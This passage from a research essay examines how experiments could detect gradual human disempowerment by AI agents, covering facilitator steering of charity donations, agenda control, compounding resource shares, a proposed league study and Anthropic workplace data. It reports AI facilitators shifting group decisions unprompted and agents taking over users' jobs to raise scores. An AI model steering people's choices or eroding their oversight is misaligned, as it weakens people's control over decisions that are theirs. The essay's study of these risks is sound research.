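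The most direct measure is the share of options that people raised first. Coders list every option, merge those that differ only in wording, and find the earliest message that contains each one. Two people should code some of the transcripts independently. Cohen's kappa then measures how far they agree beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports kappas between 0.66 and 0.79 for classifying messages by purpose, such as asking for information or agreeing on a choice. Coders who agree on 90% of messages, and would agree on 60% by chance, have a kappa of 0.75.

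A fast agent can score well on this measure by listing ten obvious options before anyone else finishes typing. Asking people to write down their ideas privately beforehand solves this, because their lists show which options they thought of without the agent.

Researchers who code only the transcript can also attribute ideas to the wrong participant. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) put 96 people into groups with three "senior" members and one dissenting "junior" member. In one condition, the junior could send objections privately to an AI system, which reworded them and posted them as its own, so anyone coding the public chat would count them as the system's ideas. The juniors participated more but felt less safe and less satisfied. When the system posted only counterarguments of its own, satisfaction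 rose.

Researchers can also record which proposals reach a vote. Suppose residents propose 8 projects and agents propose 12, but the agent in the chair puts only 10 on the ballot, 3 from residents and 7 from agents. Then 38% of the residents' proposals reach the ballot, compared with 58% of the agents', and the residents' share of the agenda falls from 40% to 30%. The agents' projects may have been better. To check, outsiders could rate all 20 projects without knowing who proposed them. The ratings would also show whether the chair had kept the residents' weakest ideas and dropped their strongest.

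Screening by prediction is harder to check. *Algorithmic Shortlisting in Participatory Budgeting* (2025) has language models predict how many votes residents' projects would receive in budget elections in Toulouse, Wrocław and Warsaw. If a city dropped every project predicted to get few votes, nobody would learn which of them would have won. Putting a few randomly chosen rejected projects to the vote would show how often the predictions are wrong.

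Researchers can easily log speaking time as turns and words. They can also record who speaks after the agent calls on someone, and compare this with how often that person speaks otherwise. Word count is only a rough guide to influence. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026), a facilitator with a learned prompt matched an "expert" one on task outcomes while using 29% fewer words, although the two were in separate studies.

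Whoever summarizes a discussion decides which parts to include. Coders can list the positions people took, then check which ones appear in the summary, how prominently, and whether any figures changed. The space given to each position also matters, because a summary can score perfectly by mentioning every objection in half a sentence. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested summaries of 1,000 opinions on each of two questions. Every model's summaries represented people who said they held minority views less well than everyone else.

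People may still like what the model writes. The Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind, drafts statements of a group's shared position from its members' opinions, then revises them in response to criticism. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study with 5,734 UK residents, who preferred its statements to those of human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% preferred the AI's version and that the statements included dissenting views. It also cites the objection that a system built to find consensus may serve deliberation badly, because deliberation need not aim at agreement.

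*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) notes that a system like this could set the agenda for a later meeting by listing what a group agrees and disagrees about. People would keep the right to approve or reject the agenda, but that right gives them less control than it seems to if the only alternative is having no agenda, as the playground vote shows.

Finally, researchers can compare the decision with what members privately wanted before the discussion. Suppose the median resident wanted $50,000 for the playground and the committee settles on $60,000. If similar groups without an agent usually end up $4,000 above their initial median, the agent's effect is about $6,000. The spread of outcomes also matters, because an agent may push some groups up and others down, and an average can hide this. People should state their preferences before the agent describes the options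 to them, so that the baseline doesn't include its influence.

A large shift is not necessarily bad, because people may have changed their minds after learning something from a colleague. Randomly varying what the agent favours, as in the advice experiments, would separate its influence from everything else in the discussion.

### Steering without persuasion in the charity experiments

Chen and colleagues' agents were ordinary members of the group. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a facilitator, who has no vote and is supposedly neutral, can still change what a group decides. Groups of three people discussed how to divide money among three charities, in three rounds with different charities each time. In each round, members privately proposed a division before and after a five-minute text chat. The final proposals determined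 how $7,200 of real donations would be split among all nine charities, with more weight given to groups whose members agreed more closely.

In the first study, 204 people tried facilitators running on three models. The second, with 675 people in 225 groups, used only Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every group had one round without a facilitator, one with a facilitator that summarised the discussion, and one with a facilitator that looked for common problems, such as agreeing too soon, and intervened. The order of the rounds was random.

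Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement, which had little room to rise because the median score after the first round's discussion was already 91 out of 100. But the split of money between the charities changed, which a measure of agreement alone would not have shown. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less with the problem-spotting facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. An even split would give each charity 33.3%, so the larger shift is about a sixth of an equal share.

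Nobody had told the facilitators to favour or disfavour any charity. After reading the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suggest that the facilitators restated divisions that members had proposed, including unusual ones, which made them look more established. This would be a mild form of agenda control. A log of who first suggested each division would credit a person, even though the agent chose which suggestions to repeat. If this explanation is right, some of the influence also passed from one participant to another rather than from people to the agent.

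The steering result is exploratory. Two facilitators and nine charities make 18 possible comparisons, some of which would look significant by chance. Both shifts had p-values below 0.001, low enough to survive a correction for 18 comparisons. However, each group discussed each charity only once, so each comparison is between roughly 75 groups and 75 others. If the test treated the three members of a group as independent, the p-values are too low. A stronger analysis would also subtract what members wanted before the discussion.

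The chat logs show how misleading a share of words can be:

| Facilitator | People's turns per round | People's words per round | Agent's share of all words (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 134 | 0% |
| Summarising | 14.0 | 128 | 59% |
| Problem-spotting | 14.0 | 132 | 48% |
| GPT-5 mini with a basic prompt (first study) | 10.9 | 100 | 85% |

With the summarising facilitator, people's share of the words fell from 100% to 41%, but they wrote only about 4% fewer words than before. GPT-5 mini seems to have displaced more of the human discussion, although the first study had no rounds without a facilitator for comparison.

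Participants preferred having a facilitator, often because they felt it included everyone, but turns were no more evenly spread with one than without. Because of this mismatch, researchers can't use satisfaction as evidence that people kept control, or even that quieter members spoke more. Feeling heard still has value in itself, and a count of turns can't show whether people listened to each other.

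### Bringing out what people know

The strongest argument for using facilitators comes from groups whose members each know something the others don't. In a hidden-profile task, every member gets only some of the facts about several options. The group must pool these facts to identify the best option, but people tend to discuss the facts they already have in common.

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026), 281 groups of five chose one of three cities for a sporting event. There were 30 facts about the cities. With each good fact counted as +1 and each bad one as −1, the best city scored 6 and the runner-up 2, but the facts on each person's sheet made the runner-up look best. Groups had ten minutes to talk under one of four conditions: no help, a single message encouraging them to share information, a sixth participant as facilitator, or GPT-4o as facilitator.

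Groups with GPT-4o mentioned 2.9 more facts than groups with no help, and 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator. Everyone contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the GPT-4o groups, compared with 39% of the unaided ones. This may be because the agent often called on people. It addressed someone by name in 68% of its messages, while human facilitators did so in 25% of theirs. Some participants said this prompted them to share more, and others felt singled out. The human facilitators were ordinary participants, so the comparison is weak evidence about how GPT-4o would compare with professionals.

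This is control over who speaks next, and here it widened the discussion but didn't improve the decision. Groups chose the best city 31% of the time with no help, 30% with a human facilitator and 23% with GPT-4o, and the differences were not statistically significant. Everyone had favoured the runner-up at the start, and information about it was more strongly associated with groups' choices than information about the best city. A group that stayed close to its members' initial preferences would appear independent on the private-preference measure but choose the wrong city.

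Córdova and colleagues had better results. Their 414 participants, in 138 groups of three, chose the best of three candidates for an academic job. One GPT-5 model checked the conversation and scored how useful it would be to summarise, to encourage a quiet member or to argue for another candidate. If a score passed 70 out of 100, GPT-5 wrote the corresponding message. The facilitator's only information about the candidates came from the chat, so it could not simply point to the right answer.

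| | No facilitator | Private messages to each member | Messages to the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that chose correctly | 15 of 46 (32.6%) | 26 of 46 (56.5%) | 26 of 46 (56.5%) |
| Private facts shared about the best candidate | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

Only the group-wide facilitator significantly increased the number of private facts that people shared about the best candidate. Relative to how much they discussed, groups whose members received private messages repeated common knowledge about half as often, which may have helped them instead.

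A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate. Both kinds of facilitation also made unanimous votes much more likely, so part of the gain could come from persuading the third member when the other two were already right. Counting the groups in which at least two members chose correctly would show how much the majority's judgement improved.

Several differences could explain why facilitation improved decisions in one experiment and not the other, but neither experiment can separate them. GPT-5 is a stronger model than GPT-4o and could challenge an early consensus. It sent a message when one seemed useful, while GPT-4o sent one every 90 seconds. The hiring task was also probably easier, because each member's information pointed to a different candidate, whereas everyone in the city task began with the same wrong favourite.

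Agenda control is harder to see when an agent messages each member privately, because it can emphasise different things to different people and nobody in the group can compare the messages. Participants rated the facilitator that wrote to the whole group higher on seven of eight questions, and some who got private messages disliked not knowing what the others had been told. Researchers can log both private and group messages, but a real committee would have a record of only the group ones.

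An agent can also add arguments that nobody in the group has made. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, ran two experiments with 1,786 and 2,611 people, who spent ten minutes in small groups discussing AI in healthcare. Three times during the chat, a bot raised an argument that the group had missed. In the first experiment, participants in each group used 16.2 distinct arguments on average with the bot and 14.7 without it. The second experiment found a similar increase, which did not differ significantly when people were told that the bot was an AI.

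The bot broadened the debate with arguments from a list that the researchers had compiled after consulting 66 experts, so the researchers had decided what was missing. The bot made three additions per discussion, and discussions gained about 1.5 arguments on average, so people may mostly have been responding to what the bot raised. In the second experiment, participants also felt that the discussion represented people's views less well.

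### Budget, commons and rule-making games

A facilitator influences one decision, but a group that writes its own rules can change who makes many later ones. Experiments that put people and language-model agents in such a group seem to be rare. Searches of recent preprints found none in which people and agents vote together on a budget, manage a shared resource or make rules that bind them all, although journals may contain some.

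In the closest experiments, groups do not govern themselves. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) includes a condition in which one person deliberates with two language models, but it mainly measures whether the person's decision is accurate. In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026), people and Grok agents occupy a network of 25 positions and repeatedly choose, from their neighbours' statements, the one that best represents the group. This shows which opinions survive, but the group never has to act on them. The common-pot game by Mutzner and colleagues involved people's money, but its "AI" was a simple script and nobody could change the rules.

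Agents have played much more complex games among themselves. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents share a fishery. Each round they decide how much to catch, then propose rules, write them as short computer programs and vote on them. The rules can fine members for overfishing, move resources between them or expel someone. The agents wrote laws that would have saved the group and then voted them down, so knowing who proposes the rules is not enough to predict which rules a group adopts. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) adds managers and elections to a game about contributing to a common fund.

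These games can't replace games that mix people and agents. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) points to one reason. Agents that agree too readily would make it look easy to pass rules that people might fight over. Games without people also can't show whether residents would notice that an agent was choosing their options, amend its rules or vote to remove it.

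One existing game could test this with little change. In a task from *M3-BENCH* (2026), five agents play eight rounds. They first vote on a minimum contribution of 0, 2 or 4 units and on how severe punishments should be, then decide what to contribute and whom to punish. The benchmark already records voting blocs and which rules pass. A researcher could give three of the seats to people and randomly assign who chooses the rules that go on the ballot. In some groups a person would choose, in others an agent would, and in a third set any member could add a rule. Halfway through, every group would vote on whether to replace whoever controls the ballot. Comparing the rules before and after that vote would show whether people who had lost control of the agenda could take it back.

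## When a measured shift is evidence of gradual disempowerment

Suppose six residents on a budget committee win 67% of disputed votes when three neighbours hold the other seats, but only 45% when three agents do. The residents may have been glad to leave dull projects to the agents, or the agents may have outmanoeuvred them. Either explanation would fit the drop, so researchers need further checks before counting it as a loss of influence.

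### Separating a loss from a choice

If people chose the shift, and would choose it again knowing what they had lost by it, it is better described as delegation than as disempowerment. Players in the bargaining game run by Zhu, Thain and colleagues voluntarily handed over nearly half of their offers, but nobody asked them whether they would do so again once they knew how the offers had turned out. A researcher could show residents on the budget committee their own decisions next to those of similar all-human committees, then let them pick the arrangement for the next session, with real money at stake.

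User satisfaction is a poor test of whether a shift is disempowering, because people can object to a bad influence only once they recognise it. *Who's in Charge?* found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions. Ratings were also above average where users had visibly adopted a false belief. They were well below average where users had acted against their own values on the assistant's advice, probably because many of those users already regretted it.

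The agents may also have changed what the residents want. Researchers could check by giving the same records to people who have never interacted with the agents and asking which arrangement they would prefer.

Competition makes people's choice to use agents harder to interpret. In a hypothetical case, the committees of five neighbourhoods compete for grants. Giving seats to agents earns a neighbourhood $4,000 and costs each of the other four $2,000. Each neighbourhood does better by using agents, whatever the others do. But if all five use them, each gains $4,000 from its own agents, loses $8,000 because of the others' agents, and ends up $4,000 worse off. Well-informed residents would keep choosing agents for their own committee and would also vote to ban them everywhere, so researchers should offer residents both choices.

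A shift matters less if people can undo it. To find out, a researcher could give residents a veto or remove the agents altogether. Once the agents have gone, however, people make 100% of the decisions by definition, so the human share can't measure recovery. The researcher needs something that could stay low, such as the number of projects residents propose:

recovery = (level after removal − level with agents) ÷ (level in groups that never had agents − level with agents)

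If residents propose 8 projects alongside agents, 11 after the agents leave, and 20 in committees that never had agents, they have recovered 3 of the 12 missing proposals, or 25%. Getting their votes back has not fully restored their habit of proposing projects. A veto can also be too expensive to use. If dismissing the agents would cost a neighbourhood half its income, residents have little practical freedom to do it. Offering them increasing sums to give up the agents would show how much money they would need to agree.

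The shift should also last beyond one session. People might defer to an unfamiliar agent in the first week and argue with it by the fourth, or they might come to rely on it more, as in Oberman's model of advice. But persistence alone is weak evidence of lost influence, because people also keep habits that work, as they did in the experiment by Brinkmann and colleagues.

Finally, skilled newcomers would win some arguments whether they were people or agents. Suppose the residents' share falls by 15 points, to 52%, when three professional planners take the other seats instead of agents. Then 15 points of the 22-point fall with agents would reflect the presence of experts, and only 7 would be specific to the agents. PieArena had no such comparison, so an experienced human negotiator might have taken as much from its students as GPT-5 did.

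This last check helps identify the cause of a shift, but passing influence to agents could matter even if planners would have gained as much. Influence that passes to planners stays with people who need wages and have to live with what the town decides. Planners are also scarce, while copies of one agent could sit on every committee in the country.

None of the experiments described so far made all four checks.

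### Which steps of the argument the experiments reach

Even a shift that passed every check would support only part of the gradual disempowerment argument. The experiments cover its steps unevenly:

| Step in the argument | Closest experiment | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Influence can shift without AI systems coordinating or seeking power | The commuting game; the charity discussions | People gained from the shift in the first, and the second result is exploratory |
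| People may not notice | Project Deal | Only 28 people could compare the two models in the mixed markets |
| AI systems pursue rewards that are already bad for people | *Worse Together*, where taking over other users' jobs often raised the total score | The users were scripted |
| Competition rewards those who delegate | The bargaining game with optional assistants | Players who declined help faced no rival group that could displace them |
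| Institutions serve people less when they need them less | None | No institution in any game depended on human work |
| Losses in one domain spread to others | None | Each game had only one domain |
| The effects build up over years | *Out of sync*, which lasted five weeks | Nothing that agents gained carried over |

The evidence is strongest for the first step, because the commuting agents could not message one another and the charity facilitators were not told to favour any cause.

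The argument depends mostly on steps that no experiment has tested. Kulveit and colleagues describe, for example, "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people and firms stop investing in skills they expect machines to replace. That leaves fewer capable people and makes the replacement more likely. It is hard to see how a one-hour game could include this, because nobody decides during the session whether to spend five years training for a job.

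### Why short sessions miss compounding

Small advantages can look harmless in an experiment that ends early. Suppose agents start with 10 of a market's 100 units of resources. They earn 10% a round, people earn 7%, and both reinvest everything. After n rounds,

agents' resources ÷ people's resources = (10 ÷ 90) × (1.10 ÷ 1.07)ⁿ

| Rounds | People's resources | Agents' resources | Agents' share |
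|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| 5 | 126 | 16 | 11% |
| 10 | 177 | 26 | 13% |
| 40 | 1,348 | 453 | 25% |
| 80 | 20,181 | 20,484 | 50% |
| 120 | about 302,000 | about 927,000 | 75% |

In a five-round session, agents would gain about one percentage point of the total wealth, which is easy to miss given the variation between groups. After 80 rounds, they hold half the wealth. People are also 224 times richer than when they started, so their disempowerment is relative.

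Researchers can also detect the advantage with fewer groups if the games are longer. If luck varies independently from round to round, the agents' advantage shifts the logarithm of the ratio above in proportion to the number of rounds, n, while the random variation grows only with the square root of n. The number of groups needed is then proportional to 1/n, so a 40-round study could detect the same advantage with an eighth as many groups as a five-round study.

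A researcher could measure the two rates of return in a short game and extrapolate, but the forecast would be very sensitive to error. Suppose the agents' estimated return is 3 percentage points higher than people's, give or take 2. If people earn 7%, the agents would reach half the total in about 48 rounds with a gap of 5 points, but in about 236 rounds with a gap of 1 point.

The rates may not stay constant either. Agents that profit from other traders' mistakes will find fewer to exploit as those traders learn or run out of money. The result also depends on what happens to the earnings. If the agents' owners withdraw 3 of their 10 percentage points each round and spend the money elsewhere, the agents' share stays at 10%. If the agents trade for people, as in Project Deal, the growing share belongs to their owners.

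Most of the experiments are designed so that shifts in influence cannot compound. De Luca and Cliff's traders started every auction round afresh, and doing well in one round of the shape-description game gave a player no extra influence over the next.

### A study with resources carried over

A longer study could test the missing steps by letting groups keep what they earn and decide how much to delegate. Each group would have five members, five seats and a common fund. Before every session, the members would vote to give agents between zero and four seats. Members who gave up a seat would still share the fund but would have no say in that session's investments. Twelve weekly sessions of seven rounds would give 84 rounds, about enough for the agents in the example above to reach half.

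To test the effect of competition, the researcher would arrange the groups in leagues of four. In half of the leagues, the groups would compete for the same customers, so one group's gain would be partly another's loss. In the other half, each group's income would depend only on its own decisions. If competition rewards delegation, groups in the competitive leagues should give up more seats, and those that give up fewer should earn less than their competitors.

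The experiment also needs to vary separately how much institutions depend on people. Each group would have a treasurer, a sixth person who decides after every session how much of the fund to pay out to members and who earns a bonus for making it grow. In half of the leagues of each kind, the fund would depend on members completing short tasks that agents aren't allowed to do. Members could refuse, so a treasurer who paid out too little would risk a strike. In the other leagues, agents could do all the work. If the argument is right, payouts would be smaller where the treasurer doesn't need the members. The treasurer would be human so that the experiment tests the incentive itself, separately from how an AI treasurer would behave.

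Two further sets of leagues would provide baselines, one without agents and one in which groups could hire skilled people on the same terms. The second would show how much of any shift was due to expertise.

After the twelfth session, every group would see its own record and the baseline results. Each group would then vote on its own use of agents, and the whole league would vote on a limit that bound all four groups. Groups that kept their agents while voting for a strict limit would be in the same trap as the five neighbourhoods. The researcher would then remove the agents for two more sessions and compare the members' investments with those of groups that never had agents, to see whether members who had spent weeks without a seat had become worse at the job.

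The groups in a competitive league affect one another, so the league is the unit of analysis. With 15 leagues for each of the four combinations and each of the two baselines, the study would need 90 leagues and 2,160 people. Comparing 30 competitive leagues with 30 others would give roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of three-quarters of a standard deviation. Paying each person $12 per session for 14 sessions would cost about $363,000.

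Keeping the groups together might be harder than paying for them. If 3% of the remaining people drop out between each session and the next, 72% will remain by the twelfth session, but only 13% of six-person groups will still be intact. The researcher would need trained human substitutes and a version of the model that stayed the same for all 14 weeks.

Even this study could show only whether the proposed incentives work on a small scale, not whether they would be strong enough to disempower a society. It would last fourteen weeks, far less than a career, the treasurer couldn't change the law, and participants who disliked the outcome could leave and live on income from elsewhere.

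### Conversations and working hours outside the laboratory

Data from real use has the scale that experiments lack, but the available figures measure something different. *Who's in Charge?* analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. It assessed whether each conversation could lead the user to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort beliefs, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300.

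The study found signs of actual harm less often. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they had taken an action that didn't reflect their values. The researchers consider these figures lower bounds, because someone who sends a message written by Claude and regrets it may never return to say so.

Small classification errors matter when events are this rare, and the researchers don't present their rates as precise. A rate of 0.076% is about 1,140 conversations in 1.5 million. If the model that classified them had wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in 2,000, it would have produced about 750 false cases. The researchers compared the model's ratings with human ones, and more than 95% were within one level on a four-level scale, but agreement that loose doesn't establish how many severe cases were real.

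The rate per conversation also doesn't show how many people are affected. If the risk were the same in every conversation, someone who had 500 conversations in a year would have about a 32% chance of at least one with severe potential to distort beliefs. But a small number of vulnerable people probably account for many of the cases. The study examined conversations separately, so it couldn't determine how the cases were distributed among people.

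More fundamentally, the study measured how conversations affect individual users, not how much influence people have over institutions. Its framework doesn't count deference or lost skills as disempowering in themselves, so it wouldn't record a loss for someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. That is sensible for judging a conversation, but an entire workforce could lose its bargaining power while every worker's beliefs remained accurate and every action reflected their values. A low rate is therefore reassuring about chatbots but provides almost no evidence about gradual disempowerment.

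Workplace data bear more directly on the argument's economic steps. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that by August 2026, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. If influence were proportional to hours worked, the human share would have been one seventh, or about 14%.

But hours measure activity. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, the count includes only sessions that employees started themselves and adds up the hours of all the agents working within them. An employee who sets ten agents to work for an hour therefore adds ten agent hours. Human hours are the number of employees times 40 a week. Among research staff alone, the ratio of agent hours to human hours was 19 to one.

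*Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report from 华尔街见闻, notes that the figure also leaves out agents that run entirely on their own. It says that agent hours first passed human hours in March, but that comparison included the autonomous agents. The two figures therefore can't show that the ratio grew from one to six between March and August.

Other findings in the same report suggest that the agents still depended heavily on people. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) notes that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in sessions waiting for human input. The share of sessions devoted to managing agents rather than doing the work itself rose from 10% to 22%. When Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, most said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. People can therefore use agents heavily while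 fully delegating only a small part of their work.

People's ability to check the agents' work is more doubtful. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) reports an estimate that someone in engineering or research would need 424 hours to read one week's output from their agents. Someone who spent a full 40-hour week reading would get through about 9% of it. Much of that output may not need reading, since software can test code automatically. Still, these employees have formal authority over far more work than they can inspect. Planting errors in the output and checking whether employees catch them would show how much of that authority is real.

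The hiring figures are the most direct evidence on whether institutions need people less. At Anthropic, between early 2025 and mid-2026, junior staff fell from 27% to 9% of new technical hires and from 21% to 14% of the technical workforce. In an April survey, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software-engineering managers said AI had led them to hire fewer people.

Yet the company tripled in size in a year. If its technical departments also tripled, they would have employed about twice as many junior people as before, even though juniors made up a smaller share of the staff. Hochstein worries about the longer term, because senior engineers have to start as juniors. A company that stops training beginners may later have to rely on agents, much as anticipatory disinvestment predicts.

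There is also some evidence of the incentive to delegate. Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who hadn't, and found that the adopters' code output rose considerably. Agent-written code was no more likely to be deleted or reverted than human-written code. However, engineers chose when to start using agents, so the busier or more enthusiastic ones may have started first. A gain in output also doesn't show that firms that refuse agents will fail.

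Anthropic is an unusual employer because it has an interest in its own product and is growing very rapidly. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews at 58 other companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring. This is consistent with institutions gradually needing fewer people, but the interviews covered only companies that had already adopted the technology, and a firm can hire less for many other reasons.

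### Whether people would push back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that scenarios of gradual disempowerment treat the public as too passive. They describe feedback in which each loss of influence causes another, but include little of the feedback that would slow the process. People interpret what is happening to them, find others with the same complaint and organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier groups.

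In its strongest form, the critique says that people could react before they have lost anything. A bank can fail because its customers expect it to fail. Similarly, the belief that AI will take over most jobs could lead to strikes, new laws or a political movement before AI can do those jobs. Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity", meaning that society's response to an expected technological threshold changes the course of the technology. If many people believe a prediction of gradual disempowerment, their response might therefore keep it from coming true.

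Jedlička also thinks countries are more likely to diverge than to all lose human influence in the same way, because the European Union, China and the United States have different labour protections, laws and degrees of state control. Even if people lost influence in some places, other places could preserve institutions that depend on people.

This is a serious objection to using the existing experiments as forecasts. Nobody in Project Deal could veto a trade, and the players in the shape-description game could not expel the agents or agree among themselves to ignore them. Such designs create the passive public that Jedlička criticises. People often responded when they had room to do so. Commuters moved to the road that agents avoided, and bargainers gave worse terms to players labelled as AI.

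Defenders of the argument can reply that people need leverage to resist, and the argument expects them to lose it. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues also anticipate the question of why people wouldn't notice and coordinate. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that money on shaping laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more workers. Reduced hiring may provoke less resistance than layoffs, since people who were never hired have no workplace to organise in. Differences between countries would help only if the cautious countries could keep up with the rest.

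Jedlička concedes that suppressing an uprising can strengthen the existing order for decades, that early technical choices can become hard to reverse, and that a gradual decline could continue for a long time before unrest interrupts it. Historical examples can't settle the matter either, since the machine-breakers lost and their employers still needed workers afterwards. The critique succeeds against the idea that the process would be smooth or inevitable, but it is less effective against the claim that people's power to resist would shrink. It also doesn't specify when resistance would win.

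Whether people can stop agents from gaining influence could depend on when they act. In the compounding example, the agents' share rises by 0.25 percentage points a round when they hold 10% of resources, and by 0.58 points when they hold 30%. People who could win back 0.3 points a round would stop the rise if they acted at the start, but would only slow it if they waited until agents held 30%. Defenders of the argument would expect the amount people can win back to shrink as they lose bargaining power, while Jedlička's account suggests it could grow as more people become angry. The proposed study could measure this by recording how many seats groups take back from agents, and how much the agents control at the time of each attempt.
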